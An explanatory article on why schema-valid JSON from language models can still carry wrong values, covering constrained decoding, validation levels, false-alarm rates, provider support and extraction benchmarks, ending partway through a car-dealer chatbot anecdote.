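# Semantic validation of model outputs beyond schema and type checking

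## What a schema guarantees and what it leaves unchecked

Programs that use a language model often need it to return a record instead of prose, with named fields and values that other software can read and act on. Most of them use JSON, a plain-text notation for such records, with a schema that formally describes the fields a record must have, their types and some of their allowed values. A record that parses and satisfies its schema is well-formed, but it can still contain a semantic error, which is a value that the schema allows but that is wrong or senseless for its purpose. Semantic validation is any check that a well-formed value makes sense, made before anything acts on the value.

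Take a shop that has a model read manufacturers' emails and write price updates for its web store. One email sets the retail price of a keyboard at 41.93 euros before tax, which comes to 49.90 with 19% tax, and offers 1,200 units from 7 December 2026. The model returns this:

```json
{
  "product": "KB-2041",
  "currency": "EUR",
  "price": 49.90,
  "quantity": 1200,
  "start_date": "2026-12-07"
}
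```

The shop's schema requires five fields and forbids any others. The product code must consist of two capital letters, a hyphen and four digits. The currency must be EUR, USD or GBP. The price must be a number above 0 and no higher than 10,000, the quantity must be a whole number of at least 1, and the start date must be a date.

### From parsing to the schema

A parser checks that the text is valid JSON, with closed quotation marks and braces and commas in the right places. It would also accept a record with a single field called "greeting". OpenAI's JSON mode guarantees that the output parses but, according to OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, does not guarantee that it matches any particular schema.

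A type check also establishes that the price is the number 49.90 and not text containing those digits. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) lists this mix-up as a separate failure from wrong content. *JSON Schema Validation* (Wright, Andrews and Hutton, 2022) defines an integer as any number with a zero fractional part, so a quantity of 1200.0 passes and 1200.5 fails.

The full schema check also confirms that all five fields are present, the currency is on the list, the product code matches its pattern, and the price is within its limits. By default, the keyword that marks a piece of text as a date is only a note to the application, and validators must not enforce it unless someone turns enforcement on. Under default settings, "next Monday" is therefore a valid start date. Wright and colleagues recommend that applications do their own semantic validation.

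OpenAI, Google and Anthropic can all enforce a schema through constrained decoding, which blocks, at each step of generation, every token (a word or piece of a word) that would break the schema. However, a refusal or a cut-off answer may not match the schema, and the companies support different parts of the schema language. OpenAI and Google accept a minimum and a maximum for numbers, but Anthropic's API returns an error for a schema that contains them, according to *Structured outputs*. A shop using Anthropic's models therefore has to test its 10,000-euro ceiling separately.

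None of the three will guarantee that the values are right. Google's *Structured outputs* tells developers to validate them in their own code. The software firm .txt, which sells constrained decoding, writes in a post for the JSON Schema project (2025) that once the form is certain, testing can concentrate on whether the model extracted the right information.

### Six errors that stay well-formed

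Suppose a model outputs a price of 4990 for an item that costs 49.90 euros. The model has written cents where the store expects euros, but the schema accepts the value because the shop also sells laptops at prices that high. The schema also accepts a price of 49.90 with the currency wrongly set to USD, because USD is on its list of allowed currencies.

A value can also land in the wrong field. Van der Loo and de Jonge (2020), in *Data Validation*, give the example of a database in which job statuses end up in the age field and ages in the job field. A type check catches this because one is a word and the other a number. The price update, however, has two numbers side by side. Swapping 49.90 and 1200 fails only because 49.90 is not a whole number. If the keyboard cost 50 euros, the schema would accept a keyboard at 1,200 euros with 50 units on offer. A date with its day and month reversed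 can also pass, since 7 December becomes 12 July and 2026-07-12 is a valid date.

A missing factor is harder to notice. If the output is 41.93, the model has copied the price before tax without multiplying it by 1.19. The result is 16% too low, which could pass for a sale price.

The value 47.90 is plausible but wrong, and the error can be detected only by checking the email. Schemas can encourage this kind of error. OpenAI requires every field to be present, so if an email gives no start date, the model has to invent one unless the schema allows an empty value. OpenAI warns that input unrelated to the schema can lead to invented content for the same reason.

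The product code KB-2014 fits the pattern but matches nothing in the catalogue. In *When JSON Is Not Enough*, Li (2026) found a similar error in a benchmark of restaurant orders, where a model accepted a burger with pineapple although the menu did not offer that addition. The best model in the benchmark produced well-formed output for every order but got only about four in five exactly right. A small shop could list all its product codes in the schema, but OpenAI limits such lists to 1,000 values per schema, and a list does not prevent the model from choosing the wrong real code. *HALLMARK*, a benchmark of citation checkers by Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), includes a similar error, in which a real document identifier is attached to details that do not match the document.

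Finally, if the original record is sent five times, each copy offers 1,200 keyboards, so the store offers 6,000 when the warehouse holds only 1,500. If the five updates are in one list, the schema can forbid exact duplicates, but it would still accept copies with different dates, and JSON Schema has no keyword for adding up the quantities.

Asking the model again is the standard remedy for malformed output. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) notes that retries help with invalid JSON but do not fix wrong answers in a valid schema. These answers pass the schema check, so they don't trigger a retry.

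### What a check would need to know

The validator is working as designed in all six cases. Its numeric rules compare a value with a constant in the schema, and it evaluates each part of a record independently so that it need not track the rest. A schema can express some conditional rules, such as a different price ceiling for each currency, but it cannot compare the price with what the shop paid if that cost varies by product and is stored in another system. *JSON Schema* (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026), the draft successor to the current specification, prohibits validation rules from accepting or rejecting input on the basis of "third factors", meaning anything besides the schema and the input. The email, the catalogue, last week's price and the stock level are all third factors.

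For a sufficiently complex format, then, JSON Schema expects two phases of validation, one structural and one semantic, with the semantic phase probably in a general-purpose programming language. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, works this way with the data that countries send it, and runs one service for structure and another for content. Morente-Oria (2025), in *Validation levels*, divides the work into six levels according to how far a check has to look:

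| Level | What the check compares | Counterpart in the price update |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The file with its agreed format | Five fields, a number for the price |
| 1 | Values within one dataset, including code lists and sums | A currency on the list; total units on offer across all updates in the batch |
| 2 | Related datasets from the same source, such as the previous period | Last week's price for the same keyboard |
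| 3 | Different sources in the same field | The manufacturer's own price list |
| 4 | Other fields within the same organisation | The warehouse's stock count |
| 5 | Data held by other organisations | Competitors' prices |

The schema covers level 0 and part of level 1. The price of 4990 looks wrong at level 2, where Morente-Oria's example rule flags any change of more than 10% from the previous period. The price of 47.90 could pass that rule if last week's price was 49.90, and then the error can be found only by checking the price against the email or the price list.

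Van der Loo and de Jonge similarly rank rules by the variety of information each one needs. They also distinguish strict rules (a weight cannot be negative) from softer ones based on experience (an economic sector will not grow by more than 5% in a quarter). A correctly stated strict rule never flags a correct value, but a softer rule sometimes will, because sectors occasionally boom and shops occasionally halve their prices. Many of the rules that would catch a wrong price are of the softer kind.

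### Four checks, and evidence from before AI

Constrained decoding guarantees a record's form and, where the provider supports them, numeric limits on its values. Range checks test whether a value lies between fixed limits, and plausibility checks compare it with other fields or known facts, for instance by testing whether the price exceeds the cost, as it should. Anomaly detection flags a value that differs too much from past values of the same quantity. In second-model review, another model, or another run of the same model, judges an output before anyone uses it.

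Two narrower tests often accompany these. A provenance check tests whether a value came from the right place in the source or can be recomputed from it, as 49.90 can be recomputed from 41.93. Reconciliation compares a recorded total with an independent count of the same thing.

The evidence on how well such checks work comes from benchmarks and accidents. Many of the accidents, including those at Citigroup, Knight Capital and the Bithumb exchange, began with a person or ordinary software rather than AI. They are still evidence about the checks because the receiving system was given only a well-formed value. A 1,000-euro limit on keyboard prices blocks a price of 4,990 euros whether a clerk or a model entered it.

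The comparison with human typing errors is less useful for predicting how often a check will succeed. Typing slips often add a zero or drop a decimal point, and a simple limit catches many of them. A model can also make errors by misreading a sentence. In Li's benchmark, a model was asked for two vegan bowls, only one of them with avocado, and ordered two with avocado, an error that no limit on quantities would catch. A check that catches most human slips may therefore catch a smaller share of a model's errors, though the difference will vary with the task.

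Models also often fail to notice a wrong value after they have used it. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) reports an experiment that planted one wrong but schema-valid argument in an agent's first call to an outside tool and compared the outcome with a run without the error. In 286 pairs of runs, the planted error turned a correct result into a wrong one, and in 157 of those the agent never repeated the call with the right argument.

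A model can also spread an error faster than a person can. When a person enters updates one by one, a colleague may see the first bad one before the fiftieth goes out. A model that misreads a manufacturer's units can reprice the whole catalogue in minutes. An error on that scale is easier to spot, since 3,000 prices rising a hundredfold at once are more noticeable than one. But the volume also creates a difficulty for every check, even a good one.

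### Why most alarms can be false

A check's catch rate is the share of wrong values it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of correct values it flags. These rates alone don't determine how likely a flagged value is to be wrong, because that also depends on how common errors are.

Suppose the shop processes 100,000 updates and 0.1% of them are wrong. A check catches 90% of the wrong ones and flags 1% of the correct ones.

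| | Wrong updates | Correct updates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| Passed | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Of the 1,089 alarms, 90 are real, or about 8%. Ten wrong prices reach the store anyway. With *p* for the share of updates that are wrong, *c* for the catch rate and *f* for the false alarm rate, the general formula, which also appears in *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026), is:

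$$\text{share of alarms that are real} = \frac{p\,c}{p\,c + (1-p)\,f}$$

Catching more errors barely increases the share of alarms that are right. A check that caught all 100 errors and still flagged 1% of the correct updates would be right in 9% of its alarms. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1%, with the catch rate back at 90%, would raise that share to 47%. The share also depends on how often the model is wrong. If 1% of the updates were wrong, the original check would be right in 48% of its alarms, so each alarm is less likely to be right as the model improves.

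Whether 8% is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. If an employee takes 20 seconds to compare each flagged update with the email, reviewing all of them takes about six hours, which is reasonable for stopping 90 errors. But with eleven false alarms for every real one, the employee may stop checking carefully. If the check instead rejects updates automatically, it blocks 999 correct prices.

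Real checkers can do far worse than this invented one. Kim and colleagues tested how well language models recognise false but neatly formatted bibliographic records without looking anything up. GPT-5.1, now an old OpenAI model, caught 83.7% of the false records but also flagged 41.1% of the correct ones. At those rates, if 2% of the references in a batch were false, about 24 of every 25 flags would be wrong. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged only 5.0% of the correct records but missed more than half of the false ones. In the same batch, about one in six of its flags would be right.

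Both rates also depend on what counts as wrong. A record that attaches the wrong conference to a real paper may be judged false or merely careless, depending on the standard, and Kim and colleagues found that the choice of standard changes which checker ranks first. The shop must likewise decide whether a start date one day late or a price off by a cent counts as wrong before it can measure its own catch rate.

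## How constrained decoding enforces a schema

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling routine picks one. Constrained decoding adds a filter between these two operations. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes the process as a loop. The filtering software, called an engine, uses the text so far to determine which tokens could come next without breaking the schema. It sets the probability of every other token to zero, a step called masking, and the sampling routine picks from the rest. The loop ends when the routine picks the token that marks the end of the output.

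### From the schema to a mask

The engine has to translate the schema into rules about which characters may come next. For a product code such as KB-2041, it can use a finite-state machine, a set of states that each accept certain characters and lead to another state. The first two states accept only a capital letter, the third only a hyphen, the next four only a digit, and the last only the closing quotation mark. Since a token often covers several characters, the engine runs the whole token through the machine. At the start of the code, "KB-" passes and "Key" fails at its second letter.

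Such machines are enough for types, lists of allowed values and simple patterns, according to the .txt post on JSON Schema. Nested objects and lists also need a stack, which records the brackets that are still open.

Engines do this work at different times. Outlines, an open-source engine, translates the whole schema before generation, which took a median of 3 to 8 seconds in most of the schema collections that Geng and colleagues timed. Guidance, another open-source engine, works out the rules during generation and needed almost no preparation. On a set of function calls, it took about 6 milliseconds per token, compared with 15 for the model running without constraints. It was faster because it can add text without running the model where the schema allows only one continuation, such as a field name.

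### What masking does to doubt

After masking, the remaining probabilities no longer add up to 1, so the engine rescales them. If *A* is the set of allowed tokens and *p(t)* is the model's original probability for token *t*, the new probability is:

$$p'(t) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p(t)}{\sum_{u \in A} p(u)} & \text{if } t \in A \\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a manufacturer's email omits the number of keyboards on offer, and the schema requires a whole number in the quantity field. When the model reaches that field, it assigns 90% probability to the word "unknown" and divides the rest among three numbers (each a single token, for simplicity).

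| Next token | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| "unknown" | 90% | 0% |
| 15 | 6% | 60% |
| 10 | 3% | 30% |
| 50 | 1% | 10% |

The three numbers had a combined probability of 10%, so each becomes ten times as likely. Sampling then returns 15 in six runs out of ten, and a system that always takes the most likely token returns it every time. The record lists 15 keyboards, exactly as it would if the model had been certain.

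Before masking, the allowed tokens had a total probability of 10%, which reflected the model's uncertainty. A company that runs its own open model could log this total and send records with low totals to an employee for review. The signal would be noisy, because the total also drops when the model would otherwise have written "fifteen" instead of "15". Allowing an empty value helps only if the model assigns probability to it rather than to the forbidden word, so OpenAI's documentation also suggests telling the model in the prompt to return empty values when the input doesn't fit the task.

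### Masking one token at a time

Most values take several tokens, and the engine rescales at every step. If *P(y)* is the original probability of a complete valid output *y*, and *Z<sub>t</sub>* is the total probability of the allowed tokens at step *t*, then masking changes the probability to:

$$P'(y) = \frac{P(y)}{Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n}$$

The totals differ from one output to another, so masking can also change which valid output is likeliest. If the shop also sold used goods, its schema might have a condition field with two allowed values, "new" and "used-good". Suppose the model starts with "used" in 60% of cases and "new" in 40%. After "used", it would continue with "-poor" 95% of the time, which the schema forbids. The mask blocks nothing at the first step, because one of the allowed values starts with "used". At the second step it leaves only "-good", so every output that starts with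 "used" becomes "used-good".

| Value | Original probability | After token masking | After rescaling whole outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "used-poor" | 57% | 0% | 0% |
| "new" | 40% | 40% | 93% |
| "used-good" | 3% | 60% | 7% |

Token masking has turned a value to which the model gave a very low probability into the most likely one. Park and colleagues described this distortion in 2024 and proposed grammar-aligned decoding, which aims for the last column instead. Computing that column exactly is infeasible for realistic outputs (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, *The Format Tax*, 2026), so practical methods approximate it with repeated sampling.

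### Which rules fit into a mask

An engine can enforce numeric limits because it can check them digit by digit. If the maximum is 10,000, it blocks a fifth digit after 4990 but may still allow a decimal point.

Enforcing a limit this way can turn an out-of-range value into a wrong value within the range. Suppose the shop starts selling a server for 12,500 euros and nobody raises the ceiling. A model that writes one digit per token gets as far as 1250, and the mask then blocks the final zero. The number has to stop there or continue with decimals, so the store may offer the server for 1,250 euros. A range check after generation would have rejected 12500 and blocked the update. Geng and colleagues give a similar hypothetical case, in which a model is about to write "89,000", the mask blocks the comma, and the model writes 890000 instead. Because masking can remove the evidence of an error,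 testing after generation seems safer to me for limits that exist to catch errors.

Rules that depend on the rest of the record are harder to enforce. To forbid duplicates in a list, the engine has to keep track of every earlier item. To apply a conditional rule, it has to change what it enforces later based on a value the model has already written. A custom engine could even add up an order's lines and force the total to match, since the lines are complete by the time the model reaches the total. But the total would then match even when the lines are wrong, so reconciling the two could no longer reveal the error. The engine still can't look up a product code in the catalogue, because the catalogue is outside both the schema and the record.

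### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google enforce

The table shows how the three companies' documentation (versions from August to October 2026) applies to the shop's schema. The last row adds a rule for updates that arrive in one list.

| Rule | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency from a list | Yes | Yes, apart from capitalisation | Yes |
| Pattern of the product code | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
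| Start date in date format | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Price no higher than 10,000 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Price above 0 | Yes | No | Not listed |
| Quantity of at least 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| No duplicate updates | Not listed | No | Not listed |

Google lists only inclusive limits, so the shop would have to write "at least 0.01" instead of "above 0". Its support for numeric limits dates from *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* (2025). OpenAI does not support numeric limits or patterns for fine-tuned models, so a shop that trains a model further on its own emails loses the price ceiling. Anthropic warns in its documentation that a value from a list may come back with different capitalisation and no error message.

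Unsupported schema rules are most dangerous when a provider ignores them without returning an error. According to dottxt's *Provider Comparison*, last checked in February 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic return an error, but Google's Gemini silently ignores the rules. The table comes from a competitor and conflicts with Google's own pages on at least one other keyword, so a developer should test Gemini's behavior before relying on either source. If the table is right, a shop could put the product-code pattern in its schema and never learn that Gemini doesn't enforce it.

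Most of Anthropic's programming libraries work around the missing limits by removing an unsupported limit from the schema and adding it to the field's description, where the model can read it. Some also check the response against the original schema. An excessive price then reaches that check unchanged. Numeric limits can cause problems even where a provider supports them. Google Cloud's *Structured output* recommends setting limits on fewer fields when the service rejects a schema as too complex.

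### How much of real schemas the engines cover

Geng and colleagues collected 9,558 schemas, most of them from public code repositories, and ran six engines on them. They counted a schema as covered if the engine accepted it and the output satisfied it. The open-source engines all used the same small model, Llama 3.2 1B, and failed if preparation or generation took more than 40 seconds. The table gives the percentage of schemas covered.

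| Schemas | No constraint | Guidance | Llamacpp | XGrammar | Outlines | OpenAI | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls | 90 | 96 | 95 | 93 | 95 | 89 | 86 |
| GitHub, 10–30 fields | 65 | 86 | 75 | 79 | 59 | 29 | 7 |
| GitHub, 30–100 fields | 38 | 69 | 57 | 52 | 29 | 12 | under 1 |
| GitHub, 100–500 fields | 13 | 41 | 39 | 28 | 3 | 9 | under 1 |

OpenAI and Gemini ran their own, stronger models, so their low figures reflect the schemas they refused. At least 92% of the schemas that OpenAI accepted in these four collections led to valid output. These results are from January 2025, before Google widened its support, and they probably understate what both companies cover now.

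An engine can also accept a schema and enforce only part of it. Geng and colleagues ran the four open-source engines on the official JSON Schema test suite, which has 45 categories of rules. XGrammar failed to process schemas in only 3 categories, but in 38 it let through at least one output that the schema forbids. Guidance rejected schemas in 25 categories and let through a forbidden output in one. Running an ordinary validator on the finished output takes very little compute and catches these forbidden outputs.

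### Does masking make answers worse?

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported that stricter output formats generally lowered accuracy on reasoning tasks, such as school mathematics problems and joining the last letters of several names. The study tested five models, comparing free text with increasingly strict formats. On the mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 74.7% when the prompt asked for JSON and 49.3% when it also specified a schema. In classification tasks, format restrictions often improved accuracy. Gemini 1.5 Flash, for example, became better at choosing among 49 diseases when it had to answer in JSON.

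Some details suggest that masking was not the cause. The fall to 49.3% came from a change in the prompt, with no mask involved. On the letter task, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode put the answer before the reasoning in every response. Tam and colleagues also tested the schema enforcement that OpenAI launched in August 2024 with *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*. With it, GPT-4o mini scored lower than in free text on the mathematics problems (91.7% against 94.6%) but higher on the letter task (86.1% against 83.1%).

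Will Kurt of .txt argued in 2024 that the experiment's poor prompts and badly designed schemas explained the losses. Geng and colleagues then used Kurt's prompts with Llama 3.1 8B and found small gains from masking. Accuracy on the mathematics problems rose from 80.1% to between 81.6% and 83.8%, depending on the engine. Both replies come from interested parties, since .txt sells constrained decoding and the Guidance project publishes Geng and colleagues' benchmark, in which its own engine came first.

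In 2026, Lee and colleagues at the University of California San Diego separated the two possible causes, the prompt and masking. They ran six open models with the same format-requesting prompt, with and without masking. Of 39 combinations of model, task and format with a significant effect, 36 showed one from the prompt alone and only 3 from masking alone. The prompt lowered scores by 3.9 percentage points on average, and masking lowered them by another 1.6. Among recent closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast did slightly better with enforced JSON than in free text. GPT-5.4 nano also performed well with JSON, but its mathematics score fell by 59 points when the engine enforced XML.

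Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, reached a similar conclusion with eleven open models. When the prompt and expected format stayed the same, masking maintained or improved accuracy. Some of that gain comes from scoring, because they count a correct answer as wrong if a program cannot extract it. Very small models may still do worse with masking. *The Constraint Tax* argues that below about 3 billion parameters, producing the format can take up a substantial part of the model's capacity.

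The practical fix is to let the model reason before the mask applies. Lee and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by having models answer freely and then convert the answer. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) does both in a single pass by switching the mask on only for the final answer, which adds 5 to 20 tokens. Anthropic's mask likewise doesn't apply to the model's separate thinking text. If the record has to include the reasoning, its field should come before the answer in the schema, because OpenAI and Google generate fields in schema order.

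Nguyen and colleagues also prove that masking cannot lower the probability of the right answer if the prompt and the reasoning stay fixed and the schema permits that answer. Masking divides the answer's probability by the totals *Z<sub>t</sub>*, none of which exceeds 1. Every question in the reasoning benchmarks in this dispute has a right answer that fits the format, but the right answer for the email with no quantity is "unknown", which the schema doesn't permit, so masking cuts its probability from 90% to zero. Wrong answers can also gain more than right ones. In the used-goods example, "new" stays at 40%, consistent with the proof, while "used-good" rises from 3% to 60%. Park's objection is therefore compatible with the proof.

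### Putting more knowledge into the mask

A mask can enforce known facts about an answer as well as its format. Nguyen and colleagues used constraints such as that a competition answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, or that joining the last letters of four names gives exactly four letters. On the letter tasks, these constraints raised accuracy by up to 17.4%, and did so more consistently than format rules. Type-constrained code generation, a line of work from 2025, applies the idea to programs. The decoder tracks the type of each variable and blocks code with type errors, such as passing text to a function that takes a number. It doesn't catch mistakes that leave the types correct, such as adding the tax twice.

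The shop could go further and build a new schema for each email. Its software would find every euro amount in the text, add 19% tax and allow only the results as prices. For the keyboard email, that leaves only 49.90, so the model can't output the plausible but wrong 47.90. But processing a new schema for every email adds a delay, and the constraint is weaker when an email contains more amounts. If the manufacturer also lists a second keyboard at 40.25 euros before tax, 47.90 is allowed again, because the mask doesn't link each price to its keyboard.

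## Valid records with wrong values in benchmarks and at a car dealer

A mask can't keep every wrong price out of a record. *The Structured Output Benchmark*, from the software company JigsawStack, measures how often 21 models produce wrong values. Each test gives the model a source text, a question and a schema, and the model has to return a record that answers the question. In one test, the source describes Hal Ashby as an American film director and Ciro Ippolito as an Italian one, and the question is whether they share a nationality. The schema requires a list of the directors' names and nationalities, a true-or-false answer, and a written explanation.

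The tests include 5,000 based on Wikipedia passages, 209 on PDF pages and 115 on recorded meetings. The models receive all the material as text, so the image and audio scores measure how well they work with text versions, not how well they interpret images or audio. People transcribed the meetings. Speech recognition software would add its own mistakes and probably lower the audio scores further.

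### Seven scores for one record

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| JSON pass rate | Share of responses that parse and satisfy the schema |
| Path recall | Share of the expected fields that are present |
| Structure coverage | The same, with a penalty for extra fields |
| Type safety | Share of values with the right type |
| Value accuracy | Share of expected values that the response matches exactly |
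| Faithfulness | Word overlap with the expected values, with partial credit |
| Perfect response | Share of records that match the answer key completely |

Only the last three scores depend on whether the values are right. Suppose the answer key has a person's name, the nationality "American" and a field for whether the person is alive. A model that gets the other two fields right but writes "United States" for the nationality gets full marks on the first four scores and 67% for value accuracy. A record that breaks the schema gets zero for value accuracy, so a low score can come from malformed output as well as wrong values.

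The table gives the best value accuracy for each kind of source, and the results of GPT-5.4, which came first in the overall ranking.

| | Text | Images | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best value accuracy | 83.0% (GLM-4.7) | 67.2% (Gemma 4 31B) | 23.7% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| JSON pass rate of that model | 97.2% | 99.5% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.4, JSON pass rate | 99.9% | 92.0% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5.4, value accuracy | 82.5% | 54.6% | 18.0% |
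| GPT-5.4, perfect responses | 48.6% | 10.1% | under 1% |

Across all sources, GPT-5.4's output matched the schema in 99.3% of cases, but its value accuracy was 79.8% and 46.9% of its responses were perfect. Text carries about 93% of the weight in these totals, and the figure for perfect responses excludes audio, so the totals are weak evidence of how the model performs on the harder sources.

On text, GPT-5.4 almost never broke the schema, so nearly all of the 17.5% of values it didn't get right were in well-formed records. Its rate of perfect responses was lower, at 48.6%, mostly because every value in a perfect response has to be right. If a record has four values and each is right 82.5% of the time, independently of the others, all four are right in 46% of records.

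On images, schema failures and wrong values are easier to confuse. Gemma 4 31B beat Gemini 2.5 Flash on value accuracy by 67.2% to 55.9%, but Gemini broke the schema in more than a fifth of its responses. Dividing each model's value accuracy by its schema pass rate roughly estimates its accuracy on well-formed records alone, where Gemini leads by 71% to 68%. Gemini may have broken the schema on the harder records, which would inflate its estimate. A team that retries malformed output would care more about the second comparison.

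The paper attributes the low audio scores to the length of the transcripts, which average about 7,400 tokens against 900 for the Wikipedia passages. But models also did worse on the image transcripts than on text, and those average only about 530 tokens. The image and audio tests also have more complex schemas, and many audio answers, such as decisions and action items, can be worded in many ways, so the benchmark can't separate the effects of length, schema complexity and wording.

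### How much of the gap is real

Exact match rejects "United States" when the expected answer is "American", "First of December" when it is "December 1st", and a correct ISBN without the letters "ISBN" in front. It also compares lists position by position, so a model that returns the right items in a different order can score zero on all of them. Enforcing order is reasonable for the lines of a receipt but hard to defend for a list of action items. Exact match also works poorly for explanations, since two correct accounts of why Ashby and Ippolito differ in nationality would rarely use the same words.

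The faithfulness score, which awards partial credit for word overlap, gives some idea of how much exact match lowers the results. GPT-5.4 rises from 82.5% to 88.7% on text, from 54.6% to 74.5% on images, and from 18.0% to 37.0% on audio. However, word overlap can also misgrade answers. "United States" still gets no credit, while a model that gave a product's target age as "25 to 35", when the meeting had settled on "15 to 35 years", gets 57% for a plain error. Neither score therefore gives the true error rate. Exact match is closer to the right standard for the shop's price updates, because a price has few acceptable variants.

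A second objection is that JigsawStack switched reasoning off wherever the provider allowed and ran GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting. Its rationale was that the answer is already in the source and that companies usually run extraction this way. But many of the text questions require combining facts from several passages, and reasoning could well help with that. The paper also concludes that a model's size does not predict its quality on this benchmark, partly because Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, scored 79.8% on text and GPT-5 scored 79.5%. The limit on GPT-5's reasoning may explain some of that result. Turning on constrained decoding made little difference, changing three models' value accuracy on audio by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points.

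JigsawStack has a conflict of interest because it ranks its own model, Interfaze-Beta, which came sixth overall. It also ranks Gemini 2.5 Flash, which helped make the benchmark. Gemini drafted schemas and answers for the text tests, which people then accepted or edited, and it checked the answers for all three kinds of source. Exact match favours a model whose phrasing resembles the answer key's, so that role may partly explain why Gemini came first on audio and fourth on text.

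### Wrong answers in the answer key

A benchmark can also mark a correct value as wrong because its own answer is wrong. JigsawStack estimated from samples that about 3% of its text records had such errors, and corrected the ones it found. Other benchmarks may have far more errors. In *LLM Structured Output Benchmarks are Riddled with Mistakes*, Goh and Mueller (2025) checked several public datasets, including collections of financial news, lease contracts and texts with personal data, and found wrong or inconsistent answers in every one. They give examples but no error rates. They work for Cleanlab, which sells error detection, and used its product for the audit. The audit predates JigsawStack's benchmark.

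Errors in the answer key matter more as models improve. If a model gets 99% of records right and the key is wrong for 3% of them, most of the model's apparent errors are mistakes in the key.

Cleanlab then released four datasets with corrected answers and tested several models on them, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro with reasoning enabled. The results are therefore relevant to two objections.

| Dataset | GPT-5, fields right | GPT-5, whole records right | Gemini 3 Pro, fields right | Gemini 3 Pro, whole records right |
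|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about data tables | 95.6% | 76% | 96.4% | 77% |
| Insurance claims | 76.7% | 30% | 77.5% | 30% |
| Financial news | 94.9% | 70% | 93.5% | 62% |
| Personal data | 97.9% | 46% | 97.9% | 44% |

So wrong values remain after both corrections, although the models got well over 90% of fields right on three of the four datasets. The insurance figures are less reliable, since they appear to be fractions of only 30 documents. Each personal-data record has 56 possible fields, so even a 2% error rate per field puts at least one wrong value in more than half of the records.

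### Three more benchmarks, and newer models

Two unrelated benchmarks from 2026 share the name ExtractBench. For the earlier one, *ExtractBench* from the AI company Contextual AI, Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026) had six models fill in records from 35 PDF documents. Their best-known result, that only 4.6% of fields were right, is mainly due to malformed output, because about half of the responses were invalid and every field in an invalid response counted as wrong. One schema for company financial reports had 369 fields and made up 84% of the total, and no model produced a valid record for it. Among valid records, 72.9% of fields were right. The clearest case of wrong values in valid records is the loan contracts, which average 137 pages and have a 13-field schema. GPT-5 returned a valid record for all ten contracts and got 86.9% of the fields right.

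Ferguson and colleagues also apply a different standard to each field. An identifier must match exactly, an amount may be off by 0.1%, and a second model checks whether two names refer to the same company. They count values the model left out separately from values it invented. The difference matters to the shop because an empty start date can stop an update, but an invented one can't.

*LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026), from the University of Applied Sciences in Berlin, comes closest to the shop's task. It tested 22 open models, with the closed GPT-4o as a reference, on 995 emails such as sick notes and support requests. GPT-4o also wrote each email from a finished record, so the correct answer was known in advance. The study compared five ways of requesting a record, which differed in whether the prompt explained the schema and whether the software enforced it.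 The choice of method mattered more than model size. It helped weaker models produce valid records, but also increased the number of wrong values.

That trade can look better in a benchmark than it would in a shop. When Tenckhoff and colleagues chose the best prompting method for each model, they deducted two points for a missing value but only one for a text value that differed from the correct answer, so a model did better by guessing than by leaving the field empty. The main score avoids this incentive but gives partial credit for similar spelling, as the table shows.

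| Answer | JigsawStack | Ferguson and colleagues | Tenckhoff and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| "ABC Corp" for "ABC Corporation" | Wrong | Right, if a model judges the field | Partly right |
| An amount 0.05% too high | Wrong | Right, if the field allows a margin | Wrong |
| Code KB-2014 for KB-2041 | Wrong | Wrong | Partly right |

The best evidence for newer models is the other *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, July 2026), which tested 14 systems on 370 business documents. It also requires exact matches, but first converts dates to a common format and ignores the order of lists. GPT-5.5 scored 88.7% in a single call and 93.6% as a coding agent, which can write scripts to read the document and check its own output. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87.1% as a coding agent. Zhang and colleagues work for LlamaIndex, whose own product came first with 95.6%. Even that score leaves about one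 value in 23 missing or wrong, though GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 already have successors.

On documents of more than 50 pages, much of the loss came from missing rows. Of the values that the GPT-5.5 agent returned, 94.0% were right, but it found only 78.6% of those it should have. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the figures were 83.7% and 26.5%. Reconciliation, such as comparing the sum of the extracted rows with the total printed in the document, can detect missing rows, which checks on individual values can't.

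Zhang and colleagues also describe a typical error in crowded forms. Many dates and amounts share the same format, so a real value from the document can end up in the wrong field.

### A loan balance as a purchase price

In June 2026, the car dealer BMW Toronto made an expensive error of this kind, in a story first reported by CBC News. A customer whose 2021 BMW X3 had serious faults asked whether the dealer would buy it back. Jalopnik's *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It* reports that "Quinn from BMW Toronto" offered 27,162.79 dollars by text message (Canadian dollars, according to The Drive). The customer asked for 28,500. Quinn replied that this seemed reasonable and that the team would consider it, and set an appointment for 3:30 that day.

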